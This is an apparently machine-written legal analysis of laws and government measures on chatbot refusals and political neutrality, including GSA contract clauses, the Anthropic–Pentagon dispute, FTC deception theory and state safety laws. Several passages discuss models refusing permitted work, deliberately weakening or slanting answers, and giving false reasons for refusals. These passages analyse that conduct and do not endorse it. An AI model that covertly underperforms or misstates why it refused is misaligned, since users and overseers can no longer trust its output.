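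Deleting the word "political" would remove one problem, but the law would then protect every lawful viewpoint, including the view that teenagers should starve themselves to lose weight. If legislators made exceptions for viewpoints they considered dangerous, the law would favor some opinions over others.

Courts would also look at the law's purpose. HB 20's main sponsor accused "West Coast oligarchs" of silencing conservatives, and the *Moody* majority quoted this as evidence of the law's aim. More careful legislators could rely on tests showing that different chatbots favor different sides. That would help, but the majority also drew Texas's purpose from its legal briefs, which described the law as a response to platforms "favoring certain viewpoints". A state defending a ban on viewpoint-based refusals would find it hard to describe the ban's purpose any other way.

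The law's coverage could also affect whether it survives. The Congressional Research Service notes that several trial courts have applied strict scrutiny to social media laws that exempt sites for news, sports or entertainment. A legislature would therefore do better to define chatbots by their technology than by what people discuss with them. The size threshold also creates some risk, because it would select only a few companies. If a court found that the law burdened expression, it would probably (about 85 percent likely) treat the law as content-based.

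### Scrutiny, interest and fit

The choice between strict and intermediate scrutiny may not matter, because under *Moody*, correcting the balance of private speech is not a valid interest for either test. The state would therefore need a different interest to justify the law.

The best model for such a law is the pair of *Turner* decisions about cable television. Federal law required cable operators to reserve some channels for local broadcast stations. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that the rule burdened the operators' editorial discretion, but reviewed it under intermediate scrutiny. It upheld the rule in 1997, after more than 18 months of further fact-finding. Cable operators controlled the line into each subscriber's home and could ruin local stations by dropping them, which would have hurt households without cable. The government's interest in protecting those households did not depend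 on what the stations said.

Texas cited *Turner* in defense of HB 20, but the majority answered that Texas, unlike Congress, wanted to change the content of speech. Alito was more receptive, noting that the cable rule in *Turner* served an interest in spreading information from many sources and that the states claimed a similar interest.

For chatbots, a true *Turner* interest would be economic. A state might fear that a few companies will use their control of phones or office software to shut out rival assistants. But a law against refusing essays because of their political viewpoint would not help those rivals. A law requiring phone makers to let users choose their assistant would serve that interest directly, without regulating chatbots' answers.

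The state could also say it is protecting customers from a secretly slanted product. That is a more respectable interest, but it supports telling customers about the slant rather than forbidding it. Under strict scrutiny the state must use the least restrictive means, and the Congressional Research Service reports that courts have asked whether options such as opt-outs, voluntary incentives or public education would work. The state could instead require disclosure or fund its own chatbot.

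The fit is poor in other ways. The law would let the developer refuse both rifle essays, but it would probably require an essay defending Nazi ideology or a poem praising a political attacker, since such writing is usually lawful. "Shorten" and "slant" are also hard to apply without an agreed standard for how long or forceful the essay should have been, so the law would probably face the kind of vagueness challenge that has created problems for Florida's consistency rule.

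If the law burdens protected expression, its chance of surviving is probably below one in ten. If it does not, the state needs only a legitimate reason, and the law would almost certainly survive. Together, these rough estimates give the law about a one-in-four chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, almost entirely because courts might decide that chatbot refusals are not expression.

### Section 230

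Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act overrides inconsistent state laws, so it could still block a state law that passed the constitutional test. Under subsection (c)(1), an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that acts in good faith to restrict access to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

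The developer would do better with subsection (c)(2) than with (c)(1), which concerns information from another source. A court could easily conclude that the company helped create what its chatbot writes. Subsection (c)(2) applies to "material" in general, so the developer would argue that by refusing a request, it restricts the availability of material it finds objectionable. The state would reply that nobody can restrict access to an essay that does not exist, and that refusing one political side is not good faith.

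The meaning of "otherwise objectionable" in Section 230 could decide the issue. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit read the phrase to cover only material similar to the listed kinds, and said the provision does not mention viewpoint-based removal. On that reading, a chatbot's refusal to write a passage degrading a religious group might qualify as refusing harassment, but its refusal to write an ordinary essay about rifles would not. The court did not decide whether Section 230 overrides HB 20, because the trade associations, NetChoice and CCIA, had given that argument one sentence in their brief. They now make the claim explicitly in their amended complaint.

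A more recent Fifth Circuit ruling may help them somewhat. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court held that federal law overrode a Texas requirement that platforms filter certain content for minors, because the requirement was "all about filtering content". The ruling is suggestive at most, since the Texas law required filtering and the hypothetical law would forbid a kind of filtering.

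Section 230 also gives the state an argument. The Fifth Circuit thought that platforms could not easily claim to be publishers under the First Amendment after telling courts for years that they were mere conduits for users. The conflict is sharper for chatbot developers. If they call a chatbot's answers their own speech to defeat a neutrality law, they weaken any claim to Section 230 immunity when an answer defames someone. A developer can reduce the conflict by claiming only the refusal as its editorial act. It can also argue, as the platforms did, that a statute about liability cannot define what the Constitution protects.

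There is perhaps a 40 percent chance that Section 230 would block the hypothetical law if the First Amendment did not. That lowers a state law's overall chance of survival to roughly one in six. Congress could avoid this problem by amending Section 230 in the same bill.

### Three narrower laws

A state could forbid a chatbot company to deny or close an account because of the user's political opinions, without regulating the chatbot's answers. *FAIR* and *PruneYard* support such a law much better than one that regulates answers, because giving someone access to a service does not make the company write anything. The common-carrier argument is also strongest here, and *Moody* left the question open.

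The law would need to let companies close accounts for what people ask the chatbot to do. Otherwise, a user who kept requesting recruiting pamphlets for a violent group could claim that the company had banned him for his politics. With that limit, the odds that the law would survive are perhaps two to one. But it would have no effect on the rifle essay, and it is unclear how often companies close accounts because of political opinions alone.

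A state could instead require a company to apply its published refusal criteria as written. The company would choose the criteria, so the state could say that it was not imposing any balance of views. Such a law would cover a developer whose published rules promise to argue either side of an issue but whose model refuses to argue one of them.

To enforce a consistency duty, a judge would have to decide whether the company had applied its editorial standards correctly, but *Tornillo* protects an editor's treatment of public issues "whether fair or unfair". Florida's consistency duty has already run into legal trouble over vagueness. A better draft would apply only when a company knows of a large, repeated departure from its criteria and does not correct it. Even that draft would probably have a little under a 50% chance of surviving. The duty could also backfire by leading companies to publish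 vaguer criteria to protect themselves.

A law that only required companies to publish their refusal criteria would have the best chance of surviving in court, probably around 80 percent. The Congressional Research Service reports that courts have upheld similar requirements for platforms' terms of service. However, Justice Thomas has said the Supreme Court should reconsider the precedent behind its lenient review of disclosure requirements.

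The law's survival would depend partly on whether it made developers use the state's definitions. A federal appeals court thought a New York law on "hateful conduct" would be unconstitutional if it made platforms adopt the state's definition in their disclosures. New York's highest court later read the law to let platforms use their own terms. By the same logic, a chatbot law should let developers describe refusals in their own categories and should not make them report how often they "discriminate by viewpoint".

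A duty to explain each refusal is riskier. The burden that troubled the Eleventh Circuit in Florida's case would be lighter for chatbots, which already reply to the user and can easily add a sentence. Texas told the Supreme Court that a brief computer-generated notice would satisfy HB 20. Accuracy is the harder problem, because a model may give a reason that did not cause its refusal. A notice naming the written rule or filter responsible would be more reliable, where the company can identify one. Users would benefit most from such a notice when a chatbot deliberately writes a weaker essay, since they may not otherwise know that it held anything back.

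## Federal contracts, consumer-deception law and investigations

Courts would probably strike down a ban on viewpoint-based refusals, but officials can push chatbot companies toward neutrality in other ways. Agencies can decline to buy models they consider slanted, regulators can treat a hidden slant as deceiving customers, and attorneys general can demand companies' records. American officials have tried all of these since mid-2025, and a senator has proposed yearly audits. Each measure gives companies a reason to change what their models refuse, though none orders them to write an essay for a member of the public.

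### The principles for models the government buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
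- Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example.

One of the order's complaints is that a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. The comparison is in effect a paired-prompt test for uneven refusals.

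The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments in a model's answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily find them. A developer that secretly barred its model from writing essays for one side of a debate about rifles would break the principle, but if it published that rule, it would have a fair argument that it had complied.

Trump also wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold on the private market. Supporters consider this the order's main strength, because the government is only choosing its own tools. Agencies will use the models they buy to summarize evidence and draft public documents, and taxpayers of every party pay for those models.

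The White House budget office followed with memo M-26-04 in December 2025. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the memo imposed transparency, documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors and directed agencies to revise their buying policies. Vendors comply largely by supplying documents, and the memo does not list requests that a model must answer.

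### "Must not refuse"

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the contracts through which agencies buy software, went much further in March 2026. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have licensed the government to use a vendor's AI system for any lawful government purpose. Under the clause, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

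This was not a viewpoint rule, because a vendor would have broken it whether its model declined both rifle essays or only one. An agency could also have demanded the passage degrading a religious group if it had a lawful government purpose, such as training a system to detect abuse.

The ban had three limits. It covered only discretionary policies, so a vendor could still refuse whatever the law required it to refuse. The ordering agency and the vendor could agree to change this part of the clause for that order. GSA added that the ban must not be read to require "retraining of the model or alteration of model weights" (the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's behavior).

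Under the retraining exception, whether a vendor had breached the ban would have depended on how the refusal was built. A vendor can switch off a filter for one customer or rewrite the model's standing instructions without changing the weights. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) therefore read the ban as a limit on filters and other guardrails that go beyond what the law requires. If a filter blocked the degrading passage, the vendor would have been in breach. If the model had learned in training to refuse it, the vendor could have answered that only retraining would remove the refusal, unless changing the instructions would have been enough.

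Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected that GSA had not defined "discretionary policies", and that safety behavior built in during training is hard to separate out or disable. The retraining exception addresses part of the second objection, but not the first. A developer may decline to give attack instructions both because giving them could be a crime and because its own rules forbid it, and the draft did not explain how to classify such a refusal.

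The clause would also have overridden any conflicting vendor policy or commercial agreement. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* described this as reversing GSA's decade-long effort to accommodate commercial software terms. The override would have applied even to companies that had not signed the contract. A consulting firm that built an agency's assistant on another company's model would have been responsible for that model's refusals.

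GSA objected to vendors deciding where the guardrails go, but it still wanted guardrails. The same draft required vendors to tell the government within seven days about any change that materially weakened a system's "safety guardrails", and to keep improving their detection of illegal or prohibited content.

There is a reasonable case for that position. Developers write their refusal criteria for the general public, and a federal analyst may need a model to summarize recruiting pamphlets or translate threats. Officials also answer to courts, inspectors and voters for whether their work is lawful. But a vendor may know better than its customer where its model is unreliable, and the draft made no exception for refusals based on that knowledge.

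A separate part of the draft, on bias, required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles and left out the executive order's exception for judgments the user can see. The government could run its own undisclosed tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a system until the vendor fixed the problem. The vendor owed "reasonable decommissioning costs" if an agency ended a contract for cause because the vendor had failed to follow the principles, but not for a breach of the refusal ban alone.

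### The clause that took effect

On June 17, 2026, GSA issued a second draft that dropped the refusal ban and the "any lawful" license but made the neutrality duty stricter. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, noted that vendors would now have to "ensure" compliance, so they could no longer excuse a failure by citing a model supplier's commercial practices. They advised contractors to record when commercial models decline government-relevant queries. The law firm Venable (2026) noted that the new draft listed ways a vendor might embed a partisan judgment, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

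Companies objected again. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics, and that the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the main complaints. GSA then cut most of that language from the final version.

| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | No refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies | Ban removed | Ban apparently still absent; "reasonable efforts" to have the model respond to factual questions |
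| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Vendor must "ensure" compliance | List of principles removed; vendor must supply related documents and testing methods on request |
| Government tests | Undisclosed tests at any time | Disclosure only if the government relies on a test to penalize the vendor | Government keeps the right to test, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
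| Vendor's own terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |
| Costs after termination | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, up to a preset cap | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that needs no formal rulemaking. According to Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause's effective date is October 19, 2026, and it applies only when the government is buying AI, not when a contractor uses AI internally. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule on November 6. Formal rulemaking was to follow, so the terms could still change.

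The final wording may contain a weak duty to answer. Vendors must use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model "to respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". The March draft required only that a system be truthful when it did respond. Read literally, the new text means a vendor falls short if its model routinely declines a federal employee's factual questions about gun deaths. It does not cover a refusal to write a persuasive essay, because a request for one seeks neither facts nor analysis. GSA may not have intended this reading, and "reasonable efforts" leaves room for safety refusals either way.

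The phrase "unsolicited ideological content" could also affect how a model refuses. A model that declines to write a joke about a politician and adds a paragraph about respect has given an opinion the user didn't request, so a short refusal would be safer.

Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, collected reactions to the final clause. Jessica Tillipman, who runs the government procurement law program at George Washington University, thought the changes showed how unworkable the neutrality requirement had been "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but worried that officials could label content "ideological" to avoid a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the clause still left an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor", though less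 than the drafts did. These concerns seem proportionate, since the clause gives officials wide discretion to suspend a model, but a vendor loses little beyond the contract itself.

### What a buyer may demand

A government has broad freedom to decide what it pays for. An agency that wants a research assistant with no political slant may specify one, just as it may tell a contractor to write a nonpartisan brochure.

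Two Supreme Court cases limit the government's power to control speech through funding and contracts. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), Congress had required groups that took federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the requirement because it used the money to control what the groups said outside the funded program. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler claimed he lost a county contract because he had criticized the county board. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors against such retaliation.

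Under these cases an agency may demand neutral answers from the system it buys, but it probably may not require the vendor to change the chatbot it offers the public. Because the same trained model often serves both the agency and the public, a duty to "train" a model neutrally can affect the public version unless the vendor builds a separate one for the government. GSA's final clause reduces this problem because it requires only reasonable efforts. The clause would probably survive a First Amendment challenge (about 85 percent likely), while a condition that explicitly covered consumer products would probably fail.

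The 2026 dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has tested how much power a buyer has over a vendor's limits on its own model. The dispute concerned military uses rather than political viewpoints, but the courts had to decide how to treat those limits.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the main appeals ruling and describes how the dispute began. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept an "all lawful uses" term within three days, and the company refused.

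Besides the government's cancellation of a contract, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes.

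Anthropic has won so far in California. In March the judge granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech (the order is reprinted in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). In August the court called the government's record "slim" and set aside the designation made under one of the statutes.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges under the other statute, declined in April to suspend the designation while the case proceeded. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one.

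The statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the definition requires no bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it has no remote off switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever.

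On the majority's reading, a developer that trains its model to decline certain tasks is arguably manipulating the product to deny a function. A sincere safety reason would be the developer's best defense under a neutrality statute, but it would not matter under this one, which still requires a national-security risk to government systems. A refusal to analyze intercepted messages could pose such a risk, but it is hard to see how a refusal to write a partisan essay could.

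Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it requires deceptive, subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety, and found that the department had excluded the company because of its "refusal to assent to a contract term", not because of the advocacy. This is the usual distinction between hard bargaining and retaliation, but it can be difficult to apply to AI companies, which tend to announce their terms and their opinions at about the same time. A vendor that publishes its refusal criteria, for example, is both stating a position and setting a condition of sale.

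The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. It argued that officials accountable to the president and the public must make decisions about war, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. That is a sound reason to choose another vendor, but a weaker reason to tell contractors not to use Claude in unrelated work.

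Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the court does not appear to have decided by early December. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, contends that the panel relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words indicate a narrower set of threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

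### Undisclosed slant as deception

The government's power as a buyer does not extend to chatbots sold to the public. For those, the Trump administration has turned to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, directed the agency to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

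The FTC published a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, after a 2–0 vote, and took comments until the end of the month. Its argument fits the test for deception that the agency has used since 1983, which asks whether a practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices:

1. A company represents, openly or by implication, that its chatbot is accurate and suitable for certain tasks.
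2. The company alters the chatbot's answers to serve an ideological goal.
3. It does not disclose that it has done so.
4. Reasonable customers expect objectivity, so they are misled about a product they rely on.

The third step matters most because it makes concealment the offense. A company that sells an openly conservative or progressive chatbot deceives nobody. The theory also fits most refusals badly, because they are not concealed. When a model replies that it cannot help with an essay, the user knows at once that it has refused.

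Consumer-deception law fits a deliberately weakened answer much better than an open refusal. Suppose a model agrees to argue against a rifle ban but, because of how its developer trained it, leaves out the best arguments. The user receives an answer that looks like the developer's best effort but isn't. A false explanation could also be deceptive, for instance if a model blamed a lack of information for a refusal that a rule had caused. Either case would be hard to prove, because the FTC would have to show that the company, rather than an ordinary limit of the model, caused the weakness.

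Publishing refusal criteria weakens a claim that the developer concealed its choices. But the criteria are also representations to customers, so the FTC can test a specific statement, such as a promise to argue either side of a political question. A case about a broken written promise would be a conventional deception case and would probably succeed if the departure were large and the company knew about it. A case based only on an implied promise of objectivity would be much weaker, with perhaps a one-in-five chance of success.

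In its proposed statement, the FTC accused Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of coercing companies into altering their models' output, and argued that federal regulation implicitly overrides such a law wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed those rules by the time of the proposal, according to Sequeira (2026), *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

The argument would be that a state that makes a company alter truthful answers forces it to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. But a company could obey both laws by telling customers about the change, and courts are reluctant to find a conflict where that is possible. A policy statement also lacks the force of a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, in the preamble to a drug-labeling rule, that its rules overrode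 state lawsuits. The FTC would need a court to agree with its reading of Section 5, and its policy statement would carry little weight in that decision.

Free-speech groups objected mainly to a federal agency judging accuracy. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" and urged the agency to return to ordinary consumer protection. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compared the proposal to the FTC's 1978 plan to limit television ads for sugary foods, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers. It also argued that the theory conflicts with *Moody* and with *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on violent video games.

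The FTC took the critics' side of this question in 2004, when two advocacy groups asked it to act against Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced". Its chairman, Timothy Muris, refused, saying that the agency could not judge the slogan without judging the news, and that the First Amendment leaves that task to the public. A chatbot company would cite his reasoning. The FTC could answer that Fox was a news organization whose viewers could see its slant every night, while chatbot users see only their own conversations and cannot easily compare them with other users'.

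The best argument for the proposal is that slant in a chatbot is unusually hard for customers to detect, and many people use chatbots for tasks in which they expect competence, not opinion. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson asked the public for evidence of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". If that evidence were strong, a rule requiring disclosure would be much easier to defend than an agency's case-by-case judgment about which answers are true.

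As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version of the proposal. Its recent demands to AI companies do not seem to depend on the proposal, because the agency is using its long-standing power under Section 5. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported demands for testimony from Anthropic executives. The reported focus on safeguards also pushes in the opposite direction from the proposal, since a company under investigation for weak safeguards has a reason to make its models refuse more.

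### The Missouri letters and informal pressure

Officials can pressure companies without adopting any rule. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which chatbots were asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. He complained that they had placed Trump last, called the answers misleading, and demanded internal records about how the companies design and train their models. He cited Missouri's consumer protection law and questioned whether the companies deserved the immunity Section 230 gives online services.

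Bailey had a legitimate general point. State attorneys general routinely investigate misleading products, and a company that advertises an objective assistant should expect questions about that claim. But a ranking of presidents on antisemitism is an opinion with no correct order to check it against, so it is a poor basis for a fraud case.

The letters also illustrate how pressure for neutrality can produce refusals, because the easiest way for a company to avoid another complaint is to train its model not to rank politicians. Press reports at the time noted, however, that Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot, Copilot, had declined to rank the presidents.

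The Supreme Court set the main limit on such pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo was New York's top insurance and banking regulator. According to the NRA, she told insurers after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the group. The justices ruled unanimously that the NRA had plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticize speech and try to persuade people, but they may not coerce a private party in order to punish or suppress views they dislike.

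Lower courts consider four factors to distinguish persuasion from coercion: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient reasonably perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. Bailey's letters look fairly coercive under this test because he was responsible for enforcing the statute he cited, demanded records, and raised the loss of a valuable immunity. His best defense is that an attorney general has to be able to ask questions before deciding whether to sue. A court would probably look at whether he had any real theory of consumer harm, and the choice of a question about presidents would hurt him.

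However, companies cannot count on quick relief. In *Twitter v. Paxton* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected as premature Twitter's suit against the Texas attorney general, who had demanded its moderation records after it banned Trump. The demand carried no penalty until a court enforced it, so Twitter had not yet been injured. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, succeeded in 2025, when the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking a Texas investigation that appeared to be retaliation for its reporting on X. Even a plaintiff that wins on the law may not get damages. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Vullo*, a lower court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

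Users have even less recourse. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Missouri and other plaintiffs accused the Biden administration of pressuring social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing to sue because they could not trace their particular injuries to the government's pressure. A user whose chatbot became more cautious after an attorney general's letter would face the same problem, and probably a worse one, because developers change their models for many reasons at once.

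Bailey's letters do not appear to have led to a lawsuit against any of the four companies, and he left office later in 2025. A state that sued over a chatbot's opinions about politicians would probably lose. But a company may decide that retraining its model is cheaper than producing years of internal records, in which case no judge would consider the question.

### Yearly audits for political bias

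Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft federal AI bill in March 2026 that would require yearly independent audits of "high-risk" AI systems for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. Congress does not appear to have enacted the bill.

Blackburn has a personal reason to distrust the companies' own tests. In 2025 she complained to Google that its Gemma model had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her, and Google withdrew the model from one of its public tools. Her supporters see a pattern of errors that harm conservatives. An outside audit would give both sides better evidence than screenshots, and it could clear a company as well as embarrass it. Audits could also catch skews that developers introduce by accident, which an intent-based law such as the first version of Texas's HB 149 would miss.

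The effect on refusals would depend on what the auditors measured. An audit for discrimination by political affiliation would compare how a model treats users of different parties. Like the original HB 149, it could miss a model that refused everyone an essay against a rifle ban. An audit for viewpoint discrimination would catch that model, and would also count its refusal to write the degrading passage as discrimination, unless the bill or the auditors made an exception for safety. It is also unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot would count as "high-risk", a label that lawmakers usually attach to systems that decide on jobs, loans or medical care.

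The auditors would need a baseline, and any baseline involves a political judgment. They could easily measure whether matched requests are refused at equal rates, but false stories accusing one party of election fraud may be more common or more harmful than those accusing the other. Correcting for that would require auditors to judge harm, but without a correction they would report some accuracy rules as bias. An audit firm that depends on the companies for business might also choose the most lenient method.

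Requiring audits for political bias raises a First Amendment problem, though a smaller one than banning viewpoint-based refusals would. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court reasoned that the reports would force companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. Requiring a finding about a model's political bias looks similar, especially if the government defines "bias". A bill that only required companies to run a specified set of paired prompts and publish the raw refusal counts would be easier to defend, because the counts are factual. It would have roughly an even chance of surviving. A bill that also made companies correct whatever the auditors called bias would probably fail for the same reasons as a direct ban.

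## Laws that require chatbots to refuse, and where they collide with neutrality

Texas forbids large platforms to suppress users' opinions, yet in October 2026 the state sued OpenAI for restraining ChatGPT too little. A chatbot company can usually satisfy both demands, because the laws and lawsuits that push chatbots toward refusing mostly concern suicide, sexual images and violence, while neutrality laws protect political opinion. Requests that combine political opinion with one of those subjects are harder to handle.

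### Suicide, self-harm and minors

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, contains one of the clearest requirements that chatbots withhold text. It covers "companion chatbots", which the act defines as chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots but may include general assistants such as ChatGPT, since many people confide in them.

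An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to anyone unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The operator must publish the protocol, which must refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis line. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

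New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires less than California's, which can require a chatbot to leave something out. Under New York's law, the operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal expressions and refer the user to a crisis service, but the chatbot may still write what the user asked for. Adding a hotline number to an essay is not a refusal, so the law barely affects neutrality. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

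Texas took a third approach in HB 149, the AI act that Capriglione sponsored. Legislators removed its ban on political viewpoint discrimination but kept a ban on developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or crime. A company that trains its chatbot not to incite or encourage such acts doesn't have that aim, even if the training sometimes fails. The act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, and it excuses a company when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. The provision therefore requires almost no refusals, though a company's written refusal criteria would be good evidence of its intent.

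A separate, stricter section of the Texas act bars companies from intentionally developing or distributing a system that holds sexual text conversations while impersonating a child. Unlike the same section's rule on sexual images, this rule does not require the state to prove that such conversations were the system's only purpose.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota has gone further by requiring AI products to refuse a whole type of request. The Minnesota Legislature's *H.F.No. 1606*, which the governor signed in May 2026, forbids anyone who controls a website, app or program from letting a user "nudify" an image. Nudifying means altering or generating an image to show an intimate body part that the original did not, realistically enough that a reasonable viewer would think the part belongs to an identifiable person. The ban exempts tools that require substantial technical or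 artistic skill from the user, so it covers one-click generators but not most photo-editing software.

The person depicted can sue for up to three times the actual damages, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The act makes no exception for consent, so, read literally, it stops an adult from altering a photograph of herself.

Only one legislator voted against Minnesota's AI nudification ban. Three women had told a House committee that a man they knew had used ordinary photographs to make pornographic images of them and dozens of others. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) also cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

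Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It called the ban an overbroad, content-based restriction on speech. One of its examples, reported by News From The States, is an AI-generated picture that President Trump posted of himself, the vice president and cabinet members in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. Because the act counts a breast as an intimate part, xAI argued that the ban could cover the men's bare chests. The example is weak because few viewers would take the scene for a real photograph. The law's lack of a consent exception is a better target. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) also complained that the legislature had not tailored the law narrowly.

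The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answered in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the ban regulates what a tool can do and so does not regulate speech. It added that the law is neutral because it treats fake nudes of politicians and pop stars alike. It also argued that xAI could not assert its users' rights because the company already prohibits them from nudifying real people. A developer defending its refusals against a neutrality law would face the same objection.

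The state is right that the ban is neutral between viewpoints, but it is probably wrong (about a 75% chance) that the ban is content-neutral, since applying it requires looking at what a picture shows. A ruling that an AI generator is merely a tool would also help states that want to forbid refusals.

Judge Donovan Frank refused three times to suspend the ban, each time without deciding the free-speech question. On July 31 he denied an emergency order because xAI had waited nearly three months after the signing (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). On September 4 he denied a preliminary injunction, again citing the delay, and found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". On September 9 he also declined to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026).

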